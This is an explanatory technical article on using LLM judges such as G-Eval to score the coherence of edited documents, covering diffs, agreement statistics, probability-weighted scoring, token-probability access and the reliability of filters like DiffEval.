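# Scoring the coherence of edited documents with LLM judges such as G-Eval, and how reliable the scores are

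## Edited documents, coherence and LLM judges

Scoring the coherence of an edited document means grading how well the text still holds together after a person or program has changed it. People used to do this grading, but since about 2023 large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have often done it instead. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It receives the change and a written criterion, and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 5. Developers use these scores to remove bad examples from training data and to compare editing systems, so errors in the scores affect both the data and the comparisons.

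### The edit and the diff

An edit task consists of an original text, an instruction, and the resulting edited text. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this structure in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* for a collection of more than 30,000 edits to Wikipedia articles, LaTeX documents, source code and database queries. According to *HyperEdit* (2025), editing is more constrained than free writing because the editor has to carry out the instruction and also leave everything else alone, and the two aims compete.

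A short passage shows how they can collide:

> The committee reviewed two proposals. The first would cap fees. The second would require disclosure. Members preferred the latter.

The instruction is to delete the sentence about disclosure. The result:

> The committee reviewed two proposals. The first would cap fees. Members preferred the latter.

The editor made the change the instruction asked for and no others. But "the latter" only makes sense when two things have been mentioned, and the passage now describes only one. A reader who guesses may well assume it means the fee cap, which is the proposal the members did not prefer.

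A diff is a listing of what an editor inserted, deleted or replaced between two versions of a text. Zeng and colleagues' notation has four labels: `[old -> new]` for a replacement, `[-old-]` for a deletion, `[+new+]` for an insertion, and `equal:` for text that stayed the same. In that notation the committee edit looks like this:

```
equal: The committee reviewed two proposals. The first would cap fees.
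[-The second would require disclosure.-]
equal: Members preferred the latter.
```

The deletion stands out. The damage does not, because it sits in a line whose label marks it as unchanged.

A diff can also omit the unchanged sentence that an edit has made incoherent. Git, the version-control program that produces many diffs, prints only three lines of unchanged text on each side of a change by default, though a setting can increase this. If every sentence has its own line, "Members preferred the latter" is close enough to the change to appear. If it were ten lines further down, the default diff would leave it out, and a judge given only the diff could not find the fault. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical notes, avoided this problem by giving its human annotators the whole draft before and after the change. It asked them whether the new text was coherent with the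 other parts of the later draft. This is the right question, because the coherence of an edit depends on how the changed text relates to the unchanged text.

### Coherence and its neighbours

Coherence is how well the sentences of a text connect and form an organised whole. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish local coherence, which is how well nearby sentences connect, from global coherence, which is how the whole text is organised. For example, a paper has methods and results, and an essay has a claim and premises that support it.

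Local coherence has several sources in their account. One is the logical relation between sentences. If a woman takes a train to Istanbul and the next sentence is "She had to attend a conference", the reader takes the second as the reason for the first. If the next sentence is "She likes spinach", the reader looks for a connection and finds none. Another source is that a text keeps returning to the same people and things instead of jumping about among them. A third is shared subject matter, which tends to produce related vocabulary. The committee edit leaves the vocabulary as uniform as before, but it breaks the continuity of reference because the last sentence refers to something no longer in the text.

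Whether a broken reference counts as a coherence fault depends on the rating form. Much of the current wording goes back to the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests that the US standards institute NIST ran in the 2000s. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* lists five readability questions, each scored from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). "Structure and coherence" and "referential clarity" are separate questions, and the committee edit would lose most of its marks under referential clarity. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of human ratings of news summaries, kept the coherence wording but had no separate question about reference. One of its sample summaries contains ambiguous pronouns and factual errors, and three expert raters gave it an average of 2.7 for coherence and 4.7 for fluency. One summary with two kinds of fault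 is weak evidence, but the experts seem to have treated unclear reference as a coherence fault, and any definition of coherence that covers how sentences connect has to include it.

Three other qualities are easy to confuse with coherence. The committee edit has all three, so an assessment that checked only those would give it full marks. Fluency concerns individual sentences, and each remaining sentence is grammatical. Factual accuracy, which Fabbri and colleagues call "consistency", concerns whether the statements agree with the source, and the members did prefer the latter of the two proposals. Instruction-following concerns whether the editor did what the instruction asked.

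Real texts can also score well on one quality and badly on another. In the 2006 contest, NIST entered a baseline that just copied the opening of the most recent news article. It had the best coherence score of the 35 automatic entries, 4.22 against 3.28 for the runner-up, and the second-worst score for content. The University of Ottawa's entry averaged 4.52 for grammar and 2.50 for coherence.

Individual raters have more trouble separating coherence from other qualities. The crowd workers who rated Fabbri and colleagues' sample summary gave it similar scores for coherence (3.2) and fluency (3.4). *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, kept ratings of coherence and consistency but dropped fluency and relevance after agreement among its annotators on the four was near zero. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022)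 had three annotators label each of 4,018 edits by the editor's purpose. Its example of a coherence edit is joining "She works hard" to "she is successful" with "therefore". Of the 393 edits that ended up with the coherence label, 312 had at least one dissenter, who usually chose clarity instead. Inferring an editor's purpose is probably harder than noticing that a reference no longer refers to anything. Even so, people disagree enough about coherence that nobody should expect an LLM judge to match their ratings closely.

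### Why a model does the grading

Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) write in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* that human rating is too slow and expensive for testing a system repeatedly during development. Fabbri and colleagues used eight raters per summary, so covering 16 systems on 100 articles took 12,800 sets of ratings. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of running a model over the same 1,600 summaries at $3.20, and estimated that human raters would cost 10 to 20 times as much. That estimate looks far too low. Fabbri and colleagues paid crowd workers about $12 an hour, so even the upper figure of $64 would buy only a little over five hours of rating, or twelve seconds per summary.

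An older automatic alternative counts overlapping words. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known measures, score a text by the word sequences it shares with a reference version written by a person. Every edit therefore needs a reference, which someone checking a new edit doesn't have. Counting overlap also misses the kind of fault at issue. Suppose a careful editor had deleted the disclosure sentence and changed the ending to "Members preferred the other". The careless version shares 13 of its 14 words with that reference, and the one word that differs counts no more than any other. Fabbri and colleagues found that most overlap measures tracked expert ratings least well on coherence, which they attribute to the method taking little account of how consecutive sentences depend on each other. Jourdan and colleagues add that such measures can score an editor well for changing nothing.

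A language model needs no reference text and can, in principle, notice when "the latter" has nothing to refer to. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which made this approach popular for criteria like coherence, had a model write its own evaluation steps before giving a score. The paper reported a correlation of 0.128 between human coherence ratings and ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering throughout.

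### Scoring one edit or comparing two

The two basic methods of LLM judging are direct scoring and pairwise comparison. In direct scoring, the judge grades one text or edit on a numerical scale. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls this "direct assessment", and other authors use "pointwise". In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidates, though some set-ups, including that of Jourdan and colleagues, also allow a tie. For the committee passage, direct scoring would grade the careless deletion alone, while a pairwise judge would compare it with the version ending in "the other".

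Direct scoring suits the usual case, where there is only one edit to judge, but its scores can be too coarse to separate a better text from a worse one. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested direct scoring and pairwise comparison on 403 pairs of chatbot replies, in which one reply used the user's history appropriately and the other did not. When each reply was scored separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. Pairwise comparison picked the appropriate reply 89.0% of the time, and made the same choice in both orders of presentation for 90.5% of pairs.

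Small differences are not always relevant, so that result does not settle the matter in favour of comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested what happens when a weaker answer has irrelevant features that the judge favours. About 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, against 9% of absolute scores. Neither experiment involved edits or coherence, so the percentages may not transfer. A plausible reading of both results is that a side-by-side view amplifies any difference between the answers, including irrelevant ones.

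### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a judge gives the committee edit a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next, neither score is much use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to LLM judges and defines reliability in this test-retest sense.

A score is valid if it measures coherence. A judge that gave the committee edit a 5 on every run because the deletion matched the instruction would be perfectly reliable, but its score would not be valid. Repeating the runs would not reveal this systematic error, and averaging them would not remove it, because averaging reduces only random error.

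Evidence that a score is valid has to come from outside the score, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists several sources. The criterion should cover all the relevant aspects of coherence, including reference. The scores should correlate with other measures of coherence, such as expert ratings. They should also change as established knowledge predicts. For instance, shuffling the sentences of a coherent text should lower its score.

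Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn that last idea into two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and it must change when an edit alters that quality. They point out that most earlier research on judges tested only the first condition, which a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass. Their experiments concern scientific claims that go beyond their evidence, but the conditions also apply to coherence. Replacing "reviewed" with "examined" in the committee passage should not change its coherence score, but deleting the disclosure sentence should lower it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since a thoroughly rewritten paragraph can be as coherent as before, while losing five words can make one incoherent. The effect also depends on the criterion, so deleting the disclosure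 sentence should not change a score for grammar.

### Rank correlation and Cohen's kappa

Most of the evidence about judges takes the form of a single number for how well their scores match human ones. Two families of statistic are in common use, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose a person and a judge each rate five edits:

| Edit | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
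| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same items, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Spearman's rho is calculated from the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item. With *n* items and no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here four of the edits are one rank apart, so Σ*d*² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares pairs of items. Five edits make ten pairs. The raters put eight in the same order and two (A with B, D with E) in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is often lower than rho on the same data, which matters when comparing a paper that reports tau with one that reports rho.

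Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond what chance would give. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. In the table the raters agree only on C, so *p*ₒ is 0.2. Each uses every score once, so *p*ₑ is 5 × (0.2 × 0.2), also 0.2, and kappa is 0, which seems harsh for a judge that was never more than a point out. The quadratic-weighted form allows for near misses by penalising each disagreement by the square of its size. The average squared gap in the table is 0.8, compared with 4 if the same scores were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8.

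Rank correlation can also mislead, because it doesn't show when a judge scores more generously than a person. Suppose a person rates four edits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho is a perfect 1 because the order is identical, but plain kappa is −0.23 and weighted kappa is 0.71. The judge would pick the same best edit as the person, but under a rule such as "accept anything that scores 4 or more", it would accept two edits where the person would accept one.

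Raw percentage agreement is the least trustworthy measure of a judge's reliability. If a person gives nine sound edits a 5 and a tenth, flawed edit a 2, a judge that always returns 5 agrees with the person on 90% of them. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0, and rho is undefined because the judge's scores are all the same. High agreement is stronger evidence of reliability when the cases are evenly divided. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) checked a judge that decided whether a predicted edit request would lead to the same edit as the user's real one. The test set held 50 pairs that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, so chance agreement was about 50%. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 93 of the 100 pairs, and kappa was 0.86.

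Human annotators do not always agree this closely with each other. When two of Jourdan and colleagues' annotators compared the same revisions of scientific paragraphs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a revision had followed the instruction and 0.33 on which revision they would prefer in their own paper.

Low reliability also limits how strongly a measure can correlate with another, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains with a rule from psychological testing. If two runs of the same measure correlate at only 0.40, the measure can correlate with a perfectly reliable standard at no more than the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. Human coherence ratings are not perfectly reliable, so the limit for a judge this inconsistent is even lower when compared with them.

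## How G-Eval turns a rubric into a number

G-Eval, published in 2023, has a language model grade one text for one quality at a time. Liu and colleagues built it for summaries and chatbot replies, not for edits, but researchers still use it as a baseline for newer ways of scoring. For the coherence of a news summary, the prompt has this layout:

```
<task introduction>
<coherence criterion, with a scale of 1 to 5>
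<evaluation steps, written by the model>
Source text: <the article>
Summary: <the summary>
Evaluation form (scores only):
- Coherence:
```

### The prompt

According to the task introduction, the model will see a summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. The introduction also includes a request to keep the instructions open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a person, so the wording was probably first written for human raters.

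The criterion defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and quotes the DUC guidelines' requirement that a summary "should not just be a heap of related information". Like SummEval, it omits the DUC question on referential clarity, so nothing in it directs a judge to the fault in the committee edit. The prompt identifies 1 only as the lowest score and 5 only as the highest, and it doesn't describe what a 2, a 3 or a 4 looks like.

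To get the evaluation steps, Liu and colleagues gave the model the introduction and the criterion, added the line "Evaluation Steps:", and let it continue. For coherence it wrote three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Check whether the summary covers those points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

The paper calls this "auto chain-of-thought". The model writes the steps before it sees any summary, and the same steps go into every prompt. The name can mislead, because a chain of thought is usually a model's reasoning about a specific case.

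Someone should read the generated steps before using them. The second step is about coverage, which is part of relevance, not coherence. A judge that followed it when grading an edit could take marks off for a deletion the user requested. In a diagram in Liu and colleagues' preprint, the third step specifies a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest score.

The prompt ends with a form that has a single blank, after the word "Coherence". The model fills it in with a number.

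### Weighting the possible scores

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is normally one token. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest way to get a score is to take the most likely digit.

Liu and colleagues found two problems with using the model's digit directly as the score. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie and the scores miss small differences between them.

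Their remedy was to multiply each possible score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*) and add up the results:

score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for two edits:

| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.80 |

For edit A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.50 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 3.20. The most likely score is 3 for both edits, so they would tie if G-Eval used only that score. Their weighted scores differ because the second most likely score is 4 for edit A and 2 for edit B.

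Weighting helps break ties, but it does little to spread out the scores when one digit dominates. If a judge puts 98% of its probability on 3 for every text, all the weighted scores fall between 2.96 and 3.04. They may still rank the texts correctly, but a rule such as "accept anything above 3.5" would reject every text.

The formula also requires the five probabilities to add up to 1. They may not, because the model can assign some probability to other tokens, such as a word or a line break. If a tenth of the total goes to such tokens and the rest keeps its proportions, edit A scores 2.88 instead of 3.20. Dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers corrects this, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does for yes-or-no verdicts. Several tokens can also spell the same answer, for instance with and without a space in front. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) adds their probabilities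 together, and warns that an interface listing only the most likely tokens may leave some of them out.

### Sampling when there are no token probabilities

In 2023, users could not see GPT-4's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues repeated each scoring request 20 times and used how often each score came up to estimate its probability. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 1, so that each score should come up about as often as its probability implies.

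Twenty samples give a rough estimate. A single sampled score for edit A has a variance of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the mean of 20 has a standard error of 0.87/√20, or about 0.2. In most runs, edit A's mean would therefore fall between 2.8 and 3.6. Edit B's scores have the same spread, and about 6% of comparisons would rank the two edits in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 300 calls per edit.

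Temperature also matters, because a lower setting makes the model choose its most likely digit more often and the others less often. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran the G-Eval set-up with ChatGPT and measured Pearson's *r*, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For coherence, *r* was 0.450 at a temperature of 1 and 0.356 at 0.3. The lower-temperature run used five samples instead of 20, but they found that using more than five made little difference.

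### What each part contributed in 2023

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and checked how well the scores still ranked summaries by coherence. They used the SummEval ratings, calculating the correlation among the summaries of each article and then averaging over articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Version | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.582 | 0.457 |
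| Without weighting | 0.560 | 0.472 |
| Without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.454 |
| Bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.513 | 0.424 |

The bare request leaves out the detailed introduction, the criterion and the steps. Dropping the steps alone lowers rho by 0.018, and dropping the introduction and criterion too lowers it by another 0.051. The ordinary written rubric therefore seems to have mattered more than either of G-Eval's two innovations. Weighting made a larger difference with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, raising rho for coherence from 0.359 to 0.440. Liu and colleagues could use real token probabilities with GPT-3.5, so sampling noise may explain part of the smaller gain with GPT-4, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

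Tau rises without weighting because of ties. Suppose a person ranks six edits from worst to best, and a judge gives the three worst a 3 and the three best a 4. The judge has separated 9 of the 15 pairs, all in the right order, and tied the other 6. Tau-b, the usual version of tau for data with ties, divides the 9 by the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs that the person and the judge separate, which are 15 and 9. The result is 9/√(15 × 9), or 0.775. Suppose weighted scores then break the six ties, four of them correctly. The judge now has 13 pairs in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, but tau falls to 11/15, or 0.733. Rho rises slightly, from 0.878 to 0.886, if the two mistakes are swaps between neighbours.

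Liu and colleagues concluded that the higher tau did not reflect a better judge. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), by a different group, treated the lower tau as a real drawback of averaging 20 calls. Later evidence favours the first view. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 9. The two replies' most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the weighted mean favoured the reply labelled as better 72% of the time, so the tied scores left out real information. Even so, breaking ties with 72% accuracy can lower tau-b if the judge ranks the untied pairs more accurately than that.

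### Whether the generated steps help

Rho fell by less than 0.02 when Liu and colleagues removed the generated steps, and Chiang and Lee asked whether differences of that size were statistically significant. Their 2023 tests used ChatGPT, a weaker judge than GPT-4. On SummEval, the steps raised *r* for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450, a significant gain, but made the fluency scores worse. On Topical-Chat, a set of rated chatbot replies, *r* for coherence rose from 0.443 to 0.468, which was not significant. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. They also could not reproduce G-Eval's published figures from the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released, though for coherence they got a tau of 0.463, close to the published 0.457.

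Model-written instructions may be more useful when they add new information. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, GPT-4 wrote scoring criteria after seeing examples that experts had rated. The researchers kept the criteria whose scores agreed best with the experts' ratings, then had GPT-4 revise them using the cases where it had disagreed. With a single call per summary, the criteria gave a rho of 0.570 for coherence on SummEval, compared with 0.535 for a prompt with no criterion. Any sensible criterion would probably have produced some of that gain.

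Newer evidence gives little support to the idea that extra instructions help in themselves. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tried adding checklists to a small judge that rated how helpful chatbot replies were. Rho was 0.288 with them and 0.315 without, a difference well within the margin of error. This test used checklists rather than G-Eval's generated steps, and it measured helpfulness rather than coherence. Still, most of the evidence for generated steps comes from one weak model from 2023. The steps may be useful as a first draft for a person to correct.

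### Reasoning before the score

Steps written in advance are different from reasoning about the text being scored, which many current models do before answering. When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT in 2023 to analyse each summary before rating it, *r* for coherence was 0.635, against 0.450 for the G-Eval set-up. Asking for the rating first and an explanation afterwards also raised *r*, to 0.557, even though the explanation could not affect a rating the model had already produced. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating picks one that is easier to justify.

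Reasoning before scoring also reduces the effect of the weighting, because the reasoning already supports a particular score and most of the probability falls on that digit. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o reasoned first, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the scale of 1 to 9. The weighted mean then differed little from the most likely digit.

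Their accuracy figures for GPT-4o, on a benchmark of labelled preferences between chatbot replies, show how the two choices interact:

| | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Without reasoning | 84.0% | 88.0% |

With a strong judge, reasoning helped slightly when the score was the most likely digit and hurt slightly when it was the weighted mean. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the weighted mean from 72.7% to 79.3%. Across all models and settings tested, the weighted mean beat the most likely digit in 92 of 120 cases.

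Other studies support letting the judge reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested small Qwen 3 models on a multilingual benchmark, where they averaged 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, though a few of the strongest held steady or improved. That study used only the final verdict, so there was no distribution for reasoning to narrow. Reasoning is probably the better choice when only the judge's text is available, but it is worth testing both options when the probabilities are available too.

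The token probabilities after one chain of reasoning reflect only that chain. Another run might turn up a different problem and produce a different score, so averaging over lines of reasoning means repeating the whole call. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 calls per item when using GPT-OSS models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems. GPT-OSS used much of the 1-to-10 scale, while Qwen3-235B gave nearly everything a score close to 10. Some judges therefore still have the problem Liu and colleagues noticed in 2023, that one digit dominates the scores, and more calls will not help much if almost all of them return the same number.

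### Which models still give token probabilities

Companies have made token probabilities harder to get since 2024. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compiled this list for closed models:

| Model | Release | Token probabilities | Most alternatives shown per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
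| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Five alternative tokens cover a scale of 1 to 5 only if each is a different score. On a 100-point scale, they would leave out at least 95 of the possible scores.

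To get token probabilities from the newer GPT models, the user mainly has to switch reasoning off. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support token probabilities. With reasoning off, users in the thread got the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but asking for two or more alternatives caused server errors. One user later found that the request worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the probabilities also disappear when the user forces the answer into a fixed data format. Many automated judges use such formats.

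Access to token probabilities can depend as much on the interface as on the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) got them from Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service but not through the native Gemini interface. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tried several closed models and got usable values only from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

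Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, since anyone who runs one locally can see all the probabilities. For closed models, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests repeated sampling, as Liu and colleagues did in 2023. Repeated sampling brings back the cost of many calls and the sampling error.

Another option is to have the judge output a confidence score. In Hsiao's method, the judge answers true or false to whether a summary is coherent and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt states that the judge has been overconfident in the past and includes an instruction to argue both sides first. Hsiao compared this method with probability-based G-Eval on SummEval, using four GPT models. Agreement between stated confidence and human ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's agreement went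 up and down. With the two GPT-5 models, stated confidence also depended less on how subjective the criterion was, but this finding is suggestive at best because it rests on three criteria, including coherence. A practical advantage of the method is that it works with any model that can write a number.

### TrustJudge

*TRUSTJUDGE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) revises G-Eval's weighting for judges whose probabilities are available. The judge scores the text on a 100-point scale. The method then normalises the score probabilities so that they add up to 1, takes the weighted mean, and converts it back to the original scale. It aims to reduce conflicts between a judge's separate scores for two texts and its verdict when it compares them directly.

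With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, plain scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with the pairwise comparison in 23.3% of pairs. G-Eval-style weighting reduced this to 15.8%, and TrustJudge reduced it to 14.9%. The figures for GPT-4o were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%. Most of the improvement came from the weighting, and TrustJudge's additions contributed about a percentage point or less. Part of the improvement also comes from how conflicts are counted. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner, so any method that breaks ties has an advantage.

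Wang, Song and colleagues mainly tested judgments of overall quality, but in a smaller test they used separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Averaged over the three, the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 52.2% to 41.5%. A judge whose results conflict on about two pairs in five is too imprecise to distinguish between edits of similar quality, even if it gives scores to two decimal places.

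Implementing TrustJudge's formula as printed gives the wrong scores. The paper's text correctly applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1, to logits, the raw values from which a model's probabilities are computed. The printed formula applies it to the probabilities themselves, which flattens them. On a 5-point scale, edit A would then score 3.04 and edit B 2.96, a gap of 0.08 instead of the correct 0.40. The conversion between scales also lacks an offset, so going from 1–100 to 1–5 turns a perfect 100 into 4.04. The missing offset doesn't change the ranking, but it would make any pass mark inaccurate.

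### A packaged coherence evaluator

Many developers can use a ready-made evaluator instead of writing a scoring formula. Microsoft offers one for coherence in its Azure AI tools. The user supplies a query and a response, and the evaluator returns a score from 1 to 5, a short written reason, and a pass or fail, with a default pass mark of 3. The score in Microsoft's sample output is a whole number. Microsoft recommends GPT-5 mini as the judge for its balance of performance and cost.

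The evaluator's definition of coherence covers the logical order of ideas and the connections between sentences and paragraphs. It also includes whether the response "directly addresses the question", which brings in relevance, much as G-Eval's second step does. The evaluator has no field for an original text or a diff. A developer could put the editing instruction in the query field and the edited document in the response field, but the score might then partly reflect whether the editor followed the instruction.

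Microsoft supports only English and warns that scores may be unreliable for responses under about 20 tokens. The edited committee passage has 14 words, so it is probably below that limit. Combining whole-number scores with a pass mark of 3 is also lenient. If a judge returned its most likely digit, edits A and B would both pass with a 3, although edit B's weighted score is 2.80.

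## Prompting a judge to grade a diff

Microsoft's evaluator has no field for a diff, so a developer who wants to grade one has to write a prompt. Zeng and colleagues published the prompt they used to filter out bad edits after a model had edited thousands of texts, too many to check by hand. In their pipeline, DiffEval, a judge scores each edit from 1 to 10, and the pipeline keeps only those that score at least 9. These edits make up InstrEditBench, a dataset for training and testing editing models. They used it to train FineEdit, a family of small models that specialise in editing.

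### How DiffEval works

GPT-4o mini writes an edit request for an unedited text, and a model carries out the request. A program then lists the differences between the two versions, and the judge scores the result.

The requests are small and exact, such as removing a duplicated line at the start of an abstract or renaming a database column. Of the 28,050 items in an early version of the collection, only 8,025 were Wikipedia prose. Even for papers in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents, the requests had to concern the markup, such as commands and labels. Most of the edits therefore had little chance of making prose less coherent.

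The judge receives the whole original text, the edit request and the diff. The diff labels text as replaced, deleted, inserted or unchanged, and the samples show only the lines that differ, with their line numbers. Zeng and colleagues use a diff instead of the full edited text because it shows the judge exactly where the change is and is much shorter.

Some of the sample diffs are hard to read because the program compares characters, not words. In one, the request was to replace the placeholder `<unk>` with "Valkyria". Both contain a "k", so the diff keeps that letter and splits the word around it:

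```
[<un -> Val]k[> -> yria]
```

In the same style, changing "latter" to "other" in the committee passage would appear as `[la -> o]t[t -> h]er`. A strong model can probably decode this, but `[latter -> other]` gives the same information and is easier to read.

### A coherence score with no definition of coherence

In outline, the judge's prompt looks like this:

```
<explanation of the four diff labels>
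1. Read the original text and the diff.
2. Decide whether the changes are correct and complete.
3. Using the evaluation criteria, rate the coherence of the
   changes from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).
Output: the number only.
<original text> <edit request> <diff>
```

The third instruction mentions "Evaluation Criteria", but the published prompt contains none. It doesn't define coherence or describe any score between 1 and 10. The only concrete test, in the second instruction, is to check that the changes are "both correct and complete", which measures instruction-following.

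Zeng and colleagues describe the score in three ways. When describing the method, they call it a "coherence score" that reflects logical consistency. When describing the dataset, they say it measures "strict adherence" to the edit request, and in an appendix they say it indicates "edit difficulty". They call the judge G-Eval, but the sample scores are whole numbers, so it probably returned a single number instead of G-Eval's probability-weighted average.

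The committee edit shows why the wording of the instruction matters. The deletion is correct and complete, so a judge that followed the second instruction literally would give it a 9 or a 10. The judge has enough information to detect that "the latter" no longer makes sense, but it has no instruction to look for such faults.

The careful editor also changed "the latter" to "the other", which nobody requested. A judge that weighs strict adherence heavily could mark the careful edit down for this second change, and the filter would then keep the incoherent version instead of the coherent one.

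Zeng and colleagues make similar choices when they mark edits by hand. In one of their examples, the request is to replace "Falcon" with "Captain America" in a sentence about the film character Sam Wilson, "formerly the Falcon". FineEdit's output calls him "formerly the Captain America", which reverses his history, but they mark it as correct. They also accept an edit that replaces the brackets in a line of code with semicolons, as requested, although the resulting code will not run. These verdicts make sense for a tool meant to do exactly what the user typed, but they don't show whether the edited text is coherent.

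### What people found when they checked the scores

To test the filter, Zeng and colleagues recruited three evaluators with degrees in computer science or a related field to check whether each edit did what the request specified and changed nothing else. The evaluators did not rate coherence, so their results show only how well the score tracks instruction-following.

One comparison concerned the input. When the judge read the full edited text, the evaluators found 85% of the accepted edits accurate. When it read the diff instead, they found 94% accurate. Each figure comes from a separate sample of 100 edits, so the uncertainty is considerable:

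- The difference is 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09.
- Its standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 0.043.
- The 95% confidence interval is 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.043, or about 1 to 17 percentage points.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than this approximation, gives a p-value of 0.06. The diff probably helped, but the gain could be trivial or very large. Accuracy among accepted edits can also rise just because the judge is stricter. A fuller comparison would have both versions of the judge score the same edits and count the good edits each rejected.

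The evaluators also checked edits on both sides of the cut-off. The last column of this table follows from their figures for the rejected edits:

| Type of text | Accurate, score of 9 or more | Accurate, score below 9 | Good edits discarded for each bad one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 97% | 87% | 6.7 |
| LaTeX | 93% | 89% | 8.1 |
| Database languages | 90% | 66% | 1.9 |
| Code | 97% | 83% | 4.9 |

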